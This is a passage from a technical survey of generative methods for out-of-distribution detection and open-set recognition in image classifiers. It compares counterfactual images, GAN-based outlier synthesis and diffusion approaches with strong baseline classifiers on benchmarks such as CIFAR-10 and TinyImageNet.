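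The comparison is fairer than Lee and colleagues' own in one respect, because Vernekar and colleagues tuned their settings on one OOD dataset per group of experiments rather than on every OOD dataset. They used NotMNIST (letters in printed fonts) for MNIST and EMNIST for Fashion-MNIST, and neither choice affects the rows above. But they tried two detection scores, the probability of the reject class and the highest probability of a known class, and reported the better one. They also did not report variation between runs.

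The comparison's main weakness is that it changes both the samples and the training method. One classifier learned from GAN samples with a uniformity penalty, and the other learned from manifold samples with a reject class. Vernekar and colleagues take the difference in results as evidence that their samples are more diverse and cover the edge better. That may be true, but the reject class could account for some or all of the difference. Training a reject class on the GAN samples and applying the uniformity penalty to the manifold samples would separate the two effects.

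### How informative are the samples?

Only one independent direction leads off the circle, but 784 − 8 = 776 lead off the manifold at an MNIST image with a latent code of 8 numbers. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that covering all of them would require many samples per training image and a lot of computation. Judging by the detection results, they found that a few samples were enough.

The large number of directions also means that the null-space calculation may contribute little. On average, only 8/784, or about 1%, of the squared length of a random direction in the 784-pixel space would lie along the manifold, so plain random noise would point almost entirely off it anyway. The noise is also faint. Vernekar and colleagues drew β from between 0.1 and 1, and a change of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels alters each by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

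Type I samples are therefore close to ordinary digits with slight graininess. Vernekar and colleagues note that the changes are mostly in the background, because the directions off the manifold are those in which real images vary least. A classifier could learn to reject such samples by checking whether the background is perfectly black, but that check would not help it reject a cleanly written letter. The good results on letters probably come more from the type II samples, but the paper does not test the two types separately.

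A different problem with type II samples is that some must look like unusual but genuine digits. The ellipsoid leaves out 5% of the training codes, so it passes through a region where real examples still occur. If the codes follow an 8-dimensional Gaussian, half of them lie more than 2.7 standard deviations from the centre, and the ellipsoid is at 3.9. Vernekar and colleagues gave the reject class a weight of only 0.1 in training, which may explain why accuracy suffered so little.

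A single Gaussian per class can also miss gaps within a class. Suppose people write a digit in two styles, and the codes form clusters at −3 and 3 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The fitted Gaussian is centred at 0, where there are no data, and the 95% boundary lies at about ±3.8, so no type II sample falls between the clusters. Vernekar and colleagues consider one Gaussian per class a fair assumption. VAE training pushes the codes towards a Gaussian shape but does not guarantee one.

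The experiments did not include colour images, and CIFAR and ImageNet were left for future work. Such images would have considerably more directions off the manifold, for example 2,944 for a 32-by-32 colour image with a code of 128 numbers.

### Learning how far to move a latent code

The distance β has to be chosen by hand. Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models*, use a generator network to set it instead. They encode each training image with a VAE, add Gaussian noise ε to its code z, and decode the result into an image x̄. The generator sets the amount of noise for each number in the code. Because every sample starts from a different training image, the method is less prone to mode collapse than an ordinary GAN.

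Two discriminators guide the generator. One, D′, compares the altered codes with real codes, and the other, D, compares the decoded images with real images. The generator learns to *raise*

$$\log D'(z + \epsilon) + \log\bigl(1 - D(\bar{x})\bigr)$$

The sum is high when the altered code looks real but the image does not. Some invented values show how this favours moderate changes:

| Change to the code | D′ | D | Sum |
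|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.39 |
| Moderate | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.02 |
| Very large | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.62 |

The weak point is the image discriminator. VAEs tend to produce slightly blurry images, so the discriminator might tell a decoded image from a real one by its blur, even if the code had hardly changed. The generated samples could then be little more than blurred training images.

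The classifier differs from both earlier designs. It has one output per class, $f_k(x)$, which learns to separate that class from the generated samples. The exponential of the output counts as evidence for the class, and the class probabilities are

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)} + 1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bigl(e^{f_j(x)} + 1\bigr)}$$

With ten classes, evidence of 90 for one class and none for the others gives that class a probability of 91/100. With no evidence for any class, each gets 1/10, whereas softmax gives an even split only when all the logits are equal.

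Sensoy and colleagues trained on the first five classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and used the other five as OOD data. On MNIST, their AUROC was 96.5%, practically the same as the 96.6% they measured for Lee and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, their AUROC of 77.5% was the highest of the methods they compared.

### A re-test on colour images

The advantage on CIFAR-10 did not hold up when Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann (2022), in *UQGAN*, re-implemented both methods with the same classifier design for each dataset. They trained on half the classes and tested on the other half as well as on other datasets. The table gives AUROC in percent:

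| Familiar images | OOD images | Ordinary | GAN-trained | Sensoy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 92.8 | 95.3 | 88.9 |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 | EMNIST letters | 91.6 | 94.6 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 classes | Other 5 classes | 64.5 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 classes | SVHN | 71.0 | 73.6 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes | Other 50 classes | 62.4 | 62.4 | 62.7 |
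| CIFAR-100, 50 classes | SVHN | 66.3 | 68.7 | 92.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 100 classes | Other 100 classes | 58.2 | 58.5 | 56.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 100 classes | SVHN | 63.3 | 61.9 | 91.4 |

Changing the latent codes helped a lot with house numbers but hardly at all with classes held out from the training dataset. The MNIST rows are similar to Vernekar and colleagues' results, with a large gain on letters and none on the digits 5–9.

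One possible reason is that these samples teach the classifier to notice how an image was made instead of what it shows. Images from another dataset often differ in sharpness, contrast or background, while held-out classes usually share these properties with the training classes. If the decoder's images are blurry, a classifier that learns to reject blur would also reject many SVHN photographs. The Fashion-MNIST split is a counterexample, because the manifold samples helped there even though all the images came from one dataset.

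The test also provides little evidence about the potential benefit of better samples, because even real examples of the unfamiliar classes were of limited use with these small classifiers. Oberdiek and colleagues trained another classifier on real images from every OOD source, including the held-out classes, and its AUROC on those classes was only 73.2% for CIFAR-10, 64.4% for CIFAR-100 and 58.6% for Tiny ImageNet.

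This pattern is not visible in averages over all the OOD data. On CIFAR-10, Sensoy and colleagues' method has an overall AUROC of 86.0%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary training, but 43% of the OOD images come from SVHN.

The GAN-trained classifier did better than the ordinary one on digits 5–9 in this test and worse in Vernekar and colleagues' test. Both differences were a few points, which is too small to rank the two reliably on this task.

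### Surrounding each class separately

UQGAN, Oberdiek and colleagues' method, trains a GAN on the latent codes of a conditional autoencoder. The generator receives a class label and produces samples just outside that class, even if they fall among another class's data. The classifier has a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so a sample can count as "not a cat" without being out-of-distribution.

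To spread the samples around a class, they add a term that depends on angles. For a training example with code z and two generated codes, let α be the angle between the lines from z to each of them. The term is the average over pairs of

$$-\log\left(\frac{\alpha}{\pi}\right)$$

The angle term is 0 if the two samples are on opposite sides of the training example, 0.69 if the angle between them is 90° and 2.30 if it is 18°. Because it measures angles from the training examples rather than the origin, it avoids the pull-away term's problem with samples on opposite sides of the data. The angle term clearly improved results on MNIST, but its effect on CIFAR-10 was less clear, which Oberdiek and colleagues attribute to the larger number of latent dimensions.

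UQGAN did somewhat better on held-out classes. The fairest comparison is between Monte Carlo dropout with and without UQGAN. Monte Carlo dropout averages 50 predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. Adding UQGAN raised the AUROC from 63.5% to 71.3% on CIFAR-10, from 63.0% to 67.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.1% to 62.0% on Tiny ImageNet. However, UQGAN's parameter study measured detection on the same OOD datasets used for testing, while the competing methods ran with recommended settings.

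### Generators that aim directly at the edge

BDSG, the boundary generator described earlier, does not use a classifier. In *Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)*, Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021) developed a version based on a GAN that estimates density. Its boundary generator starts as a copy of a generator that imitates the data, and its samples then move outwards, whereas those of a generator with random initial weights would have to approach the data from outside.

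Both generators have been tested on colour images, but only as anomaly detectors. For TailGAN trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance score was 218 for CIFAR-10 images and 516 for CIFAR-100 images. On baggage X-rays, it was 319 for normal bags and 741 for abnormal ones containing objects such as knives. The anomalies scored higher on average, as they should, but the averages do not show how much the individual scores overlap.

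The distances do not always match what the images look like, either. When Dionelis and colleagues trained BDSG on the digits 1 to 9, the average distance was 66 for the digit 0 and only 31 for pictures of clothing. Neither paper trains a classifier on the generated samples, so it is unknown whether they would improve one.

*BaCOUn* (2020) trains a classifier to label points at the edge of the data as OOD, and reports that the classifier also labels regions far from the data as OOD. One of its tests used the Wine Quality dataset, a table of wine measurements with quality grades. The model's uncertainty was higher for wines with grades left out of training than for wines with grades included in it.

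### Manifolds inside a diffusion model

The closest successor for colour photographs is NCIS, introduced in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024). It models each class inside Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts. For each training photograph, NCIS starts with the vector that represents the class name in a prompt and adjusts it slightly to make Stable Diffusion more likely to produce that photograph. The adjusted vectors serve as latent codes.

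Doorenbos and colleagues object to fitting a simple Gaussian to such vectors, as Dream-OOD does, because nothing suggests that the vectors are distributed that way. Their method, NCIS, first passes the vectors through an invertible network trained to make some of its outputs nearly zero for every example of a class. On the circle, one such output could be a point's distance from the origin minus 1, and one of the remaining outputs could be its angle. The near-zero outputs describe departures from the manifold, and the others describe movement along it. NCIS then fits a Gaussian to all the outputs, picks points where its density is low, and converts them back into vectors and then into images. One procedure can therefore produce samples like both of Vernekar and colleagues' types, and the invertible network lets the boundary follow the shape of a curved class.

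NCIS outperformed earlier methods of generating outliers on CIFAR-100 and on 100 ImageNet classes. It relies on Stable Diffusion, so these results do not show what a manifold model could achieve from the classifier's training set alone. Doorenbos and colleagues also found that training on generated outliers biases detectors towards low-level image statistics, and that suitable changes to the training images reduce this bias.

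## How do counterfactual images stand in for unknown classes?

Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes while flagging inputs from classes absent from training. The unknown classes often come from the same dataset as the known ones, so a classifier trained on the digits 0 to 4 may have to flag the digits 5 to 9. Oberdiek and colleagues found that, for colour photographs, separating known from unknown classes within a dataset was harder than telling photographs from house numbers.

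Several groups have tried to imitate the unknown classes with generated images. Some blend known classes, and others alter a real image until the classifier no longer recognises it, producing what is called a counterfactual image. The first tests showed gains of one or two points, but later work gained far more by training the ordinary classifier better.

### Blending known classes

In *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) say they were the first to use a GAN for this task. They trained a conditional GAN, whose generator receives a random vector and a class code, which is a list of weights with 1 for the desired class and 0 for every other. After training, they gave the generator mixed codes, for instance 0.6 for "3" and 0.4 for "5". The weights always add up to one, though some can be negative.

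The method assumes that unknown classes share features with the known ones, as letters and digits share strokes. A new combination of those features might then resemble a class the classifier has never seen. On MNIST, a generator trained on the digits 2 to 7 produced some images that looked like an 8 or a 9.

Many blends still look like one of the known classes, so Ge and colleagues filter them. They treat the class with the largest weight as the correct label and keep an image only if an ordinary classifier predicts something else. An image can therefore pass even when the classifier is confident about it. If a code with 0.55 for "3" and 0.45 for "5" produced a perfect 5, the image would pass the filter, and the next classifier would learn to reject it.

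The images that pass become the reject class of a new classifier. Its scores then go through OpenMax, an earlier method that lowers a class's score when an image's features are unusually far from that class's average.

On MNIST and on HASYv2, a set of handwritten symbols, adding the generated images raised accuracy on unknown classes by up to about 10 points over OpenMax alone. On ImageNet photographs, adding them brought no obvious improvement. Some blends had unrealistic colours and shapes, and others looked like a single class. Ge and colleagues suggest that photographs of different objects have too few features in common for the method's main assumption to hold.

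### From a real image to a counterfactual one

Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, start from a real image instead of a class code. For a picture of a 3, the counterfactual image shows what it would look like if it belonged to no known class but was otherwise as similar as possible to the original. The name comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed statements such as "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" as being about the situation most similar to the real one in which kangaroos have no tails.

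The procedure has five steps:

1. **Train the networks.** Train an ordinary classifier C on the K known classes. Separately, train an encoder E, which turns images into latent codes, and a generator G, which turns codes back into images.
2. **Encode.** Pick a random training image x and compute its code E(x).
3. **Move the code.** Starting from E(x), use a fixed number of gradient steps to lower

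$$\|z - E(x)\|^2 + \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{C(G(z))_i}\Bigr)$$

4. **Decode.** Turn the final code z* into an image G(z*) and label it K+1.
5. **Retrain.** After making 6,400 such images, add them to the training set and train a classifier with a reject class, starting from the weights of C.

All the networks stay fixed during steps 2 to 4, so the method avoids the conflicting updates that make joint training unstable. Each generated image also starts from a different real one, which helps keep the images varied.

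In the formula, $C(G(z))_i$ is the classifier's logit for class $i$. The unknown class has a logit fixed at zero. Since $e^0 = 1$, softmax gives the image a probability of $1/(1 + \sum_i e^{C(G(z))_i})$ of belonging to the unknown class. The second term is the negative logarithm of this probability, so lowering the term raises the probability.

With two known classes, the term behaves as follows. The last column shows the KL term that Lee and colleagues' generator lowers:

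| Logits | Second term | Probability of "unknown" | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4.04 | 2% | 1.33 |
| 4 and 4 | 4.70 | 1% | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 1.10 | 33% | 0 |
| −3 and −3 | 0.09 | 91% | 0 |

The KL term is zero whenever the two logits are equal, so it cannot distinguish an image that strongly resembles both classes from one that resembles neither. The counterfactual objective separates these cases because it uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. An image halfway between two known classes therefore does not satisfy the objective if both of its logits are high.

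The squared distance in the first term limits how far the code moves. Suppose a training image has logits of 4 and 0, which give a total of 4.04 before the code moves. If moving the code by 1 unit brought both logits to 0, the total would fall to 2.10. If moving it by 2 units brought them to −3, the total would be 4.09, worse than not moving at all. With these numbers, the search would stop at an image close to the original that the classifier is only doubtful about.

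The search relies on the classifier giving unfamiliar images lower logits, but ordinary cross-entropy does not directly train it to do so, because adding the same constant to all K logits leaves the loss unchanged. The method also does not check the finished images, so one that still looks like a 3 to a person can end up in the reject class.

### Why a reconstruction loss and a Wasserstein critic?

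Neal and colleagues could have used a standard DCGAN, but its training penalises any image outside the training distribution, and it tends towards mode collapse. They train the encoder and the generator together to lower

$$\sum_x \|x - G(E(x))\|_1 - D(G(E(x)))$$

The first part is the reconstruction loss, the total pixel difference between each training image and its decoded copy. A generator that collapsed onto a few images would have a high loss because it couldn't reproduce the rest of the training set. This loss also makes step 2 possible, since the search needs a code that decodes to something close to the original image.

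Reconstruction alone tends to give blurry images, so the second part rewards images that D scores as realistic. D is a Wasserstein critic, which gives each image an unbounded score instead of a probability. The generator therefore keeps its training signal even when its images are obviously artificial. An added penalty keeps the slope of the score close to 1.

Searching over latent codes instead of pixels restricts the search to images that the generator can produce. A search over pixels would produce adversarial examples, which look unchanged to a person but mislead the classifier. However, the critic trains only on real images and reconstructions, not on images decoded from latent codes that the search has changed, so the realism of the counterfactual images depends on how well the generator interpolates.

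### The measured gain

Neal and colleagues compared their method with a plain confidence threshold and with their own variant of Generative OpenMax. The variant uses the same encoder and generator as their method, blends the codes of two training images, and keeps the generated images that the classifier labels with less than 50% confidence.

For CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST, six random classes were known and the other four unknown. For CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, four CIFAR-10 classes were known, and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes were unknown. TinyImageNet had 20 known and 180 unknown classes. The table gives the average AUROC over five random splits, in percent, with the standard deviation where the paper reports one:

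| Dataset | Confidence threshold | Blended images | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 ± 3.8 | 67.5 ± 4.4 | 69.9 ± 3.8 |
| SVHN | 88.6 ± 1.4 | 89.6 ± 1.7 | 91.0 ± 1.0 |
| MNIST | 97.8 ± 0.6 | 98.4 ± 0.5 | 98.8 ± 0.4 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 82.7 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 58.0 | 58.6 |

Counterfactual images came first on all six tests, but the gains over a confidence threshold were only 0.9 to 2.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the gain of 2.2 points is smaller than the standard deviation, so the two methods' ranges overlap heavily. On SVHN and MNIST, the ranges just touch. Much of the variation is probably because some splits are harder than others. If every method was tested on the same five splits, the gain could still be consistent across them, but the paper does not list the results by split.

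The new method also had a score of its own. Neal and colleagues subtract the highest known-class probability from the probability of the reject class:

$$P^* = P(K+1 \mid x) - \max_{i \le K} P(i \mid x)$$

Suppose two images both have a reject probability of 0.3. The first has a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and scores −0.3. The second has its remaining 0.7 spread evenly over six known classes and scores +0.18, so it counts as more likely to be unknown. The adjusted score therefore combines the reject class with ordinary confidence. Neal and colleagues say the adjustment improves detection but give no results without it, so it is unclear how well the reject class works alone.

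Extra training may also explain some of the gain. The final classifier starts from the weights of an already trained classifier and trains further. Its accuracy on the known CIFAR-10 classes rose from 80.1% to 82.1%, but the paper does not compare it with a classifier trained for just as long without the generated images.

### The explorer network

Later methods returned to training a generator alongside the classifier. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (Jang and Kim, 2021) uses three parts. The teacher is an ordinary classifier, trained in advance. The student is the final classifier, with a separate yes-or-no output for each known class and one for "unknown". The explorer is a GAN.

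The teacher turns hard labels into softer ones. An image of a 7 that the teacher classifies with very high confidence keeps a target of 1 for "7". For images it classifies with less confidence, the target drops to as low as 0.7, and the rest goes to "unknown". The student learns to give an atypical 7 a slightly higher probability of being "unknown".

The explorer's generator learns to lower

$$\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\log(1 - D(G(z))) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}\bigl(\text{unknown}, S(G(z))\bigr)\bigr]$$

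where $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the student S labels the sample as unknown. This is close to Lee and colleagues' generator loss, with an "unknown" label in place of an even split. The student then trains on the samples as unknowns, but only on those for which its score is below 0.3 for every known class.

The filter prevents the student from learning to reject copies of the training data. It also prevents the student from learning from samples on which it is confidently wrong. In a two-dimensional test with four classes, no sample passed the filter until after 19 epochs. The first samples to pass lay in the middle, between the classes, and their positions kept changing afterwards.

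Jang and Kim found that the explorer did not help on its own. With MNIST digits as known classes and letters as unknown, adding only the explorer did not improve results, while adding only the teacher helped more as the number of unknown classes grew. With CIFAR images, the explorer alone had almost no effect or made results slightly worse. Adding both improved results considerably. They conclude that the student needs the teacher's hints before it can guide the explorer to useful samples.

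On the six standard tests, the full method had an average AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 80.8% for counterfactual images. But the student's architecture reached 89.5% when trained without a teacher or an explorer. The generated images therefore account for at most 1.5 points of the 10.2-point difference, and those 1.5 points also include the teacher's contribution.

### Confusing samples

*Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that learns a reciprocal point in feature space for each class, which represents everything outside that class. The further an image's features are from the "not cat" point, the higher the probability of "cat". Training moves the known classes to the outside of a bounded region, and unknown images should end up near the middle, close to all the reciprocal points.

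An optional GAN adds what they call confusing samples. Its generator learns to raise

$$\log D(G(z)) + \beta\, H(z)$$

where H is an entropy that is highest when the sample is equally far from every reciprocal point. The classifier also learns to raise H on these samples, so both networks work towards the same goal, as they do for the shared KL term in Lee and colleagues' method. H has the same blind spot as the KL term, too. Chen and colleagues want samples close to all the reciprocal points, but a sample equally far from all of them has just as high an H, whatever the distance.

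Chen and colleagues added two safeguards for the classifier. It uses batch normalisation, which rescales features by their average and spread within a batch. They normalise real and generated images separately because the two have different statistics. They also follow each update on generated images with another on real images alone, which they call focus training.

The table shows how much each part contributed for a CIFAR-10 classifier, a 34-layer ResNet. Each cell gives TNR95 and then AUROC, in percent:

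| Training | CIFAR-100 as OOD | SVHN as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.9 / 86.3 | 32.1 / 90.6 |
| Lee and colleagues' joint training | 35.8 / 87.8 | 34.7 / 92.2 |
| Reciprocal points, no generated images | 47.0 / 89.7 | 53.8 / 93.2 |
| With confusing samples, shared normalisation | 46.3 / 88.8 | 44.7 / 90.9 |
| With confusing samples, no focus training | 46.7 / 89.7 | 71.0 / 95.6 |
| With confusing samples, both safeguards | 48.5 / 90.3 | 79.1 / 96.6 |

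Without separate normalisation, the classifier did worse with the generated images than without them, and training on MNIST collapsed. With both safeguards, the generated images raised the AUROC by 3.4 points for house numbers but by only 0.6 for the more similar CIFAR-100 photographs, although one would hope that samples close to the data would help more with similar images. Focus training also gives the classifier extra updates on real images, and Chen and colleagues do not report the effect of those updates without the generated images.

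The table also includes another test of Lee and colleagues' method on a stronger network. Joint training raised the AUROC by about 1.5 points on each dataset, nearly the same gain that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found on CIFAR-10 in their re-test.

On the six open-set tests, confusing samples improved the AUROC of the reciprocal-point classifier by 0.1 to 2.0 points. The largest gain was on TinyImageNet, from 76.2% to 78.2%.

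### What does a stronger ordinary classifier achieve?

Jang and Kim, and Chen and colleagues, both reported large gains over a confidence-threshold baseline, whose AUROC they listed as 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and 57.7% on TinyImageNet. Those figures come from Neal and colleagues, whose own method improved on them only slightly. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found that the published code trained every model for only 30 passes through the data. Training the baseline for 100 passes gave an AUROC of 68.9% on TinyImageNet.

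They then trained the ordinary classifier as well as they could, with 600 passes, more varied distortions of the training images and a better learning-rate schedule. They also tried replacing confidence with the largest logit as the score. For a fair comparison, they retrained two methods that use generated images with similar improvements. The table gives AUROC in percent:

| Dataset | Counterfactual images, original | Counterfactual images, retrained | Confusing samples, retrained | Ordinary classifier, confidence | Ordinary classifier, largest logit |
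|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | 91.0 | 89.9 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.9 | 87.2 | 93.9 | 90.1 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR+10 | 83.8 | 91.1 | 98.1 | 95.6 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR+50 | 82.7 | 90.3 | 96.7 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 58.6 | 62.6 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 83.0 |

Better training raised the ordinary classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 22 points, ten times the original gain from counterfactual images. The retrained counterfactual method scored below the ordinary classifier with a confidence threshold on all six datasets. Confusing samples did much better, but their average differed by only 0.03 points from that of the largest logit. Training with them on TinyImageNet took 7.5 hours per split, versus 2.5 for the ordinary classifier.

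Vaze and colleagues argue more generally that a classifier's accuracy on known classes largely determines how well it flags unknown ones. Across three methods and the standard datasets, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. This may partly reflect differences between datasets, since easy ones such as MNIST give high values of both whatever the method. But the pattern also held within TinyImageNet, where successive improvements in training raised accuracy from 64% to 84% and AUROC from 70% to 83%. Among ResNets of different sizes trained on ImageNet, the correlation was at least 0.99.

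Their explanation is that feature vectors lengthen much more during training for known images than for unknown ones. Longer feature vectors give larger logits, so the largest logit tends to be lower for an unknown image, although softmax cancels most of this difference. This pattern in the logits supports the counterfactual search's assumption that low logits indicate an unfamiliar image. It also suggests why the search adds so little, since a well-trained classifier already has the signal that the generated images are supposed to provide.

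### Is the comparison fair to generated images?

The generator may partly explain the poor result for counterfactual images. Vaze and colleagues improved only the last stage, in which the classifier with a reject class learns from the finished images, since they were studying the effect of classification accuracy rather than trying to build the best possible generator. A modern generator might have produced more useful images, but it would have to make up a gap of 20 points on TinyImageNet.

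The comparison also leaves out the cases where generated images might matter most. Vaze and colleagues built a harder set of tests, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, whose unknown classes are bird species, car models or aircraft types that closely resemble the known ones. On the hard split of the bird data, scoring by the largest logit gave an AUROC of 79.3%, and the reciprocal-point classifier gave 75.5%. Training with confusing samples took too much computation on these larger images, so there is no result for that method.

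Opinions still differ. Wang, Mu and colleagues, in *Exploring Diverse Representations for Open Set Recognition*, write that generative models often perform better than discriminative ones in open-set recognition, but may be unstable or require too much computation on complex tasks. This covers all generative models, including those that measure density or reconstruct images, so it is not specifically a defence of synthetic unknowns.

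Synthetic unknowns also may not need a generator. *LORD Leveraging Open Set Recognition with Unknown Data* (2023) reports that mixup, which averages the pixels of pairs of training images, is an effective substitute for a collection of real outliers, and that light restrictions on which blends to use improve it. Ge and colleagues blended classes in latent space because they expected averages of pixels to look implausible. If mixup is effective, synthetic unknowns may not have to look like a plausible new class.

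*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found that Outlier Exposure, which trains on real outliers, was the best method on standard benchmarks but performed poorly in a larger test. Scores that depend on the magnitude of the features, such as the largest logit, were consistently promising. Methods that did well at OOD detection also tended to do well at open-set recognition, so the lesson about strong baselines probably applies to both.

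### Open-set recognition in 2025 and 2026

According to *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), most new open-set methods no longer generate samples of unknown classes, because doing so requires complex training and the samples may not represent real unknowns. The paper's own method adds random noise to the classifier's weights and measures how much its predictions change.

GANs are still used in some specialised fields. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) uses a method derived from Generative OpenMax, with an extra unknown class, to recognise drones by their radio signals.

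Diffusion models now replace the encoder and generator that Neal and colleagues used. *Unsupervised Learning for Class Distribution Mismatch* (2025) starts from a real image, uses a diffusion model to erase its class, and trains on the result as a negative example. This negative example is close to a counterfactual image, except that class names guide the change instead of a classifier's logits.

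In *The Finer the Better*, Wang, Duan and Liao (2026) try to generate unknowns that closely resemble a known class without belonging to it. They extract the features that matter most for recognising the class, perturb them, and use them to steer a pretrained diffusion model. They describe the resulting images as similar to known classes overall but different in local details. The full method beat earlier ones by nearly 3% in accuracy and 5% on a combined score for known and unknown classes. It also includes new ways of training text prompts, so the generated images account for only part of the gain.

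Another approach represents unknown classes with text instead of generated images, so it needs no image generator. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, classifies an image by comparing it with short texts. *Unknown Text Learning for CLIP-Based Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* learns texts that stand for unknown classes, using only a few examples of the known ones.

Large pretrained models also strengthen the baseline. *Open Horizons*, by Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, compared three pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 without retraining them, and CLIP separated known from unknown classes best on every measure. However, CLIP's training data probably included pictures of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the "unknown" classes are new only to the small classifier on top.

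Some concepts remain unfamiliar to models even after pretraining. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 vision-language models on 560 concepts. All 37 did worse on the harder half of the images, and newer models were not always better.

The hard cases that Vaze and colleagues collected are still in use. *SmoothOperator* (2026) uses their bird, car and aircraft data. It changes how label smoothing spreads probability over the known classes during training, and it doesn't generate any images.

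Detection still suffers when accuracy on the known classes is low. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) trained a classifier of brain recordings on three types of seizure, which it identified correctly in 55% to 74% of cases, depending on the types chosen. Its AUROC for unknown types was 55.1% with a confidence threshold and 64.2% with the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Neal and colleagues' search lowers the same quantity, apart from the added 1, to create a counterfactual image. The benchmark uses the score directly to detect unknown types, without generating images.
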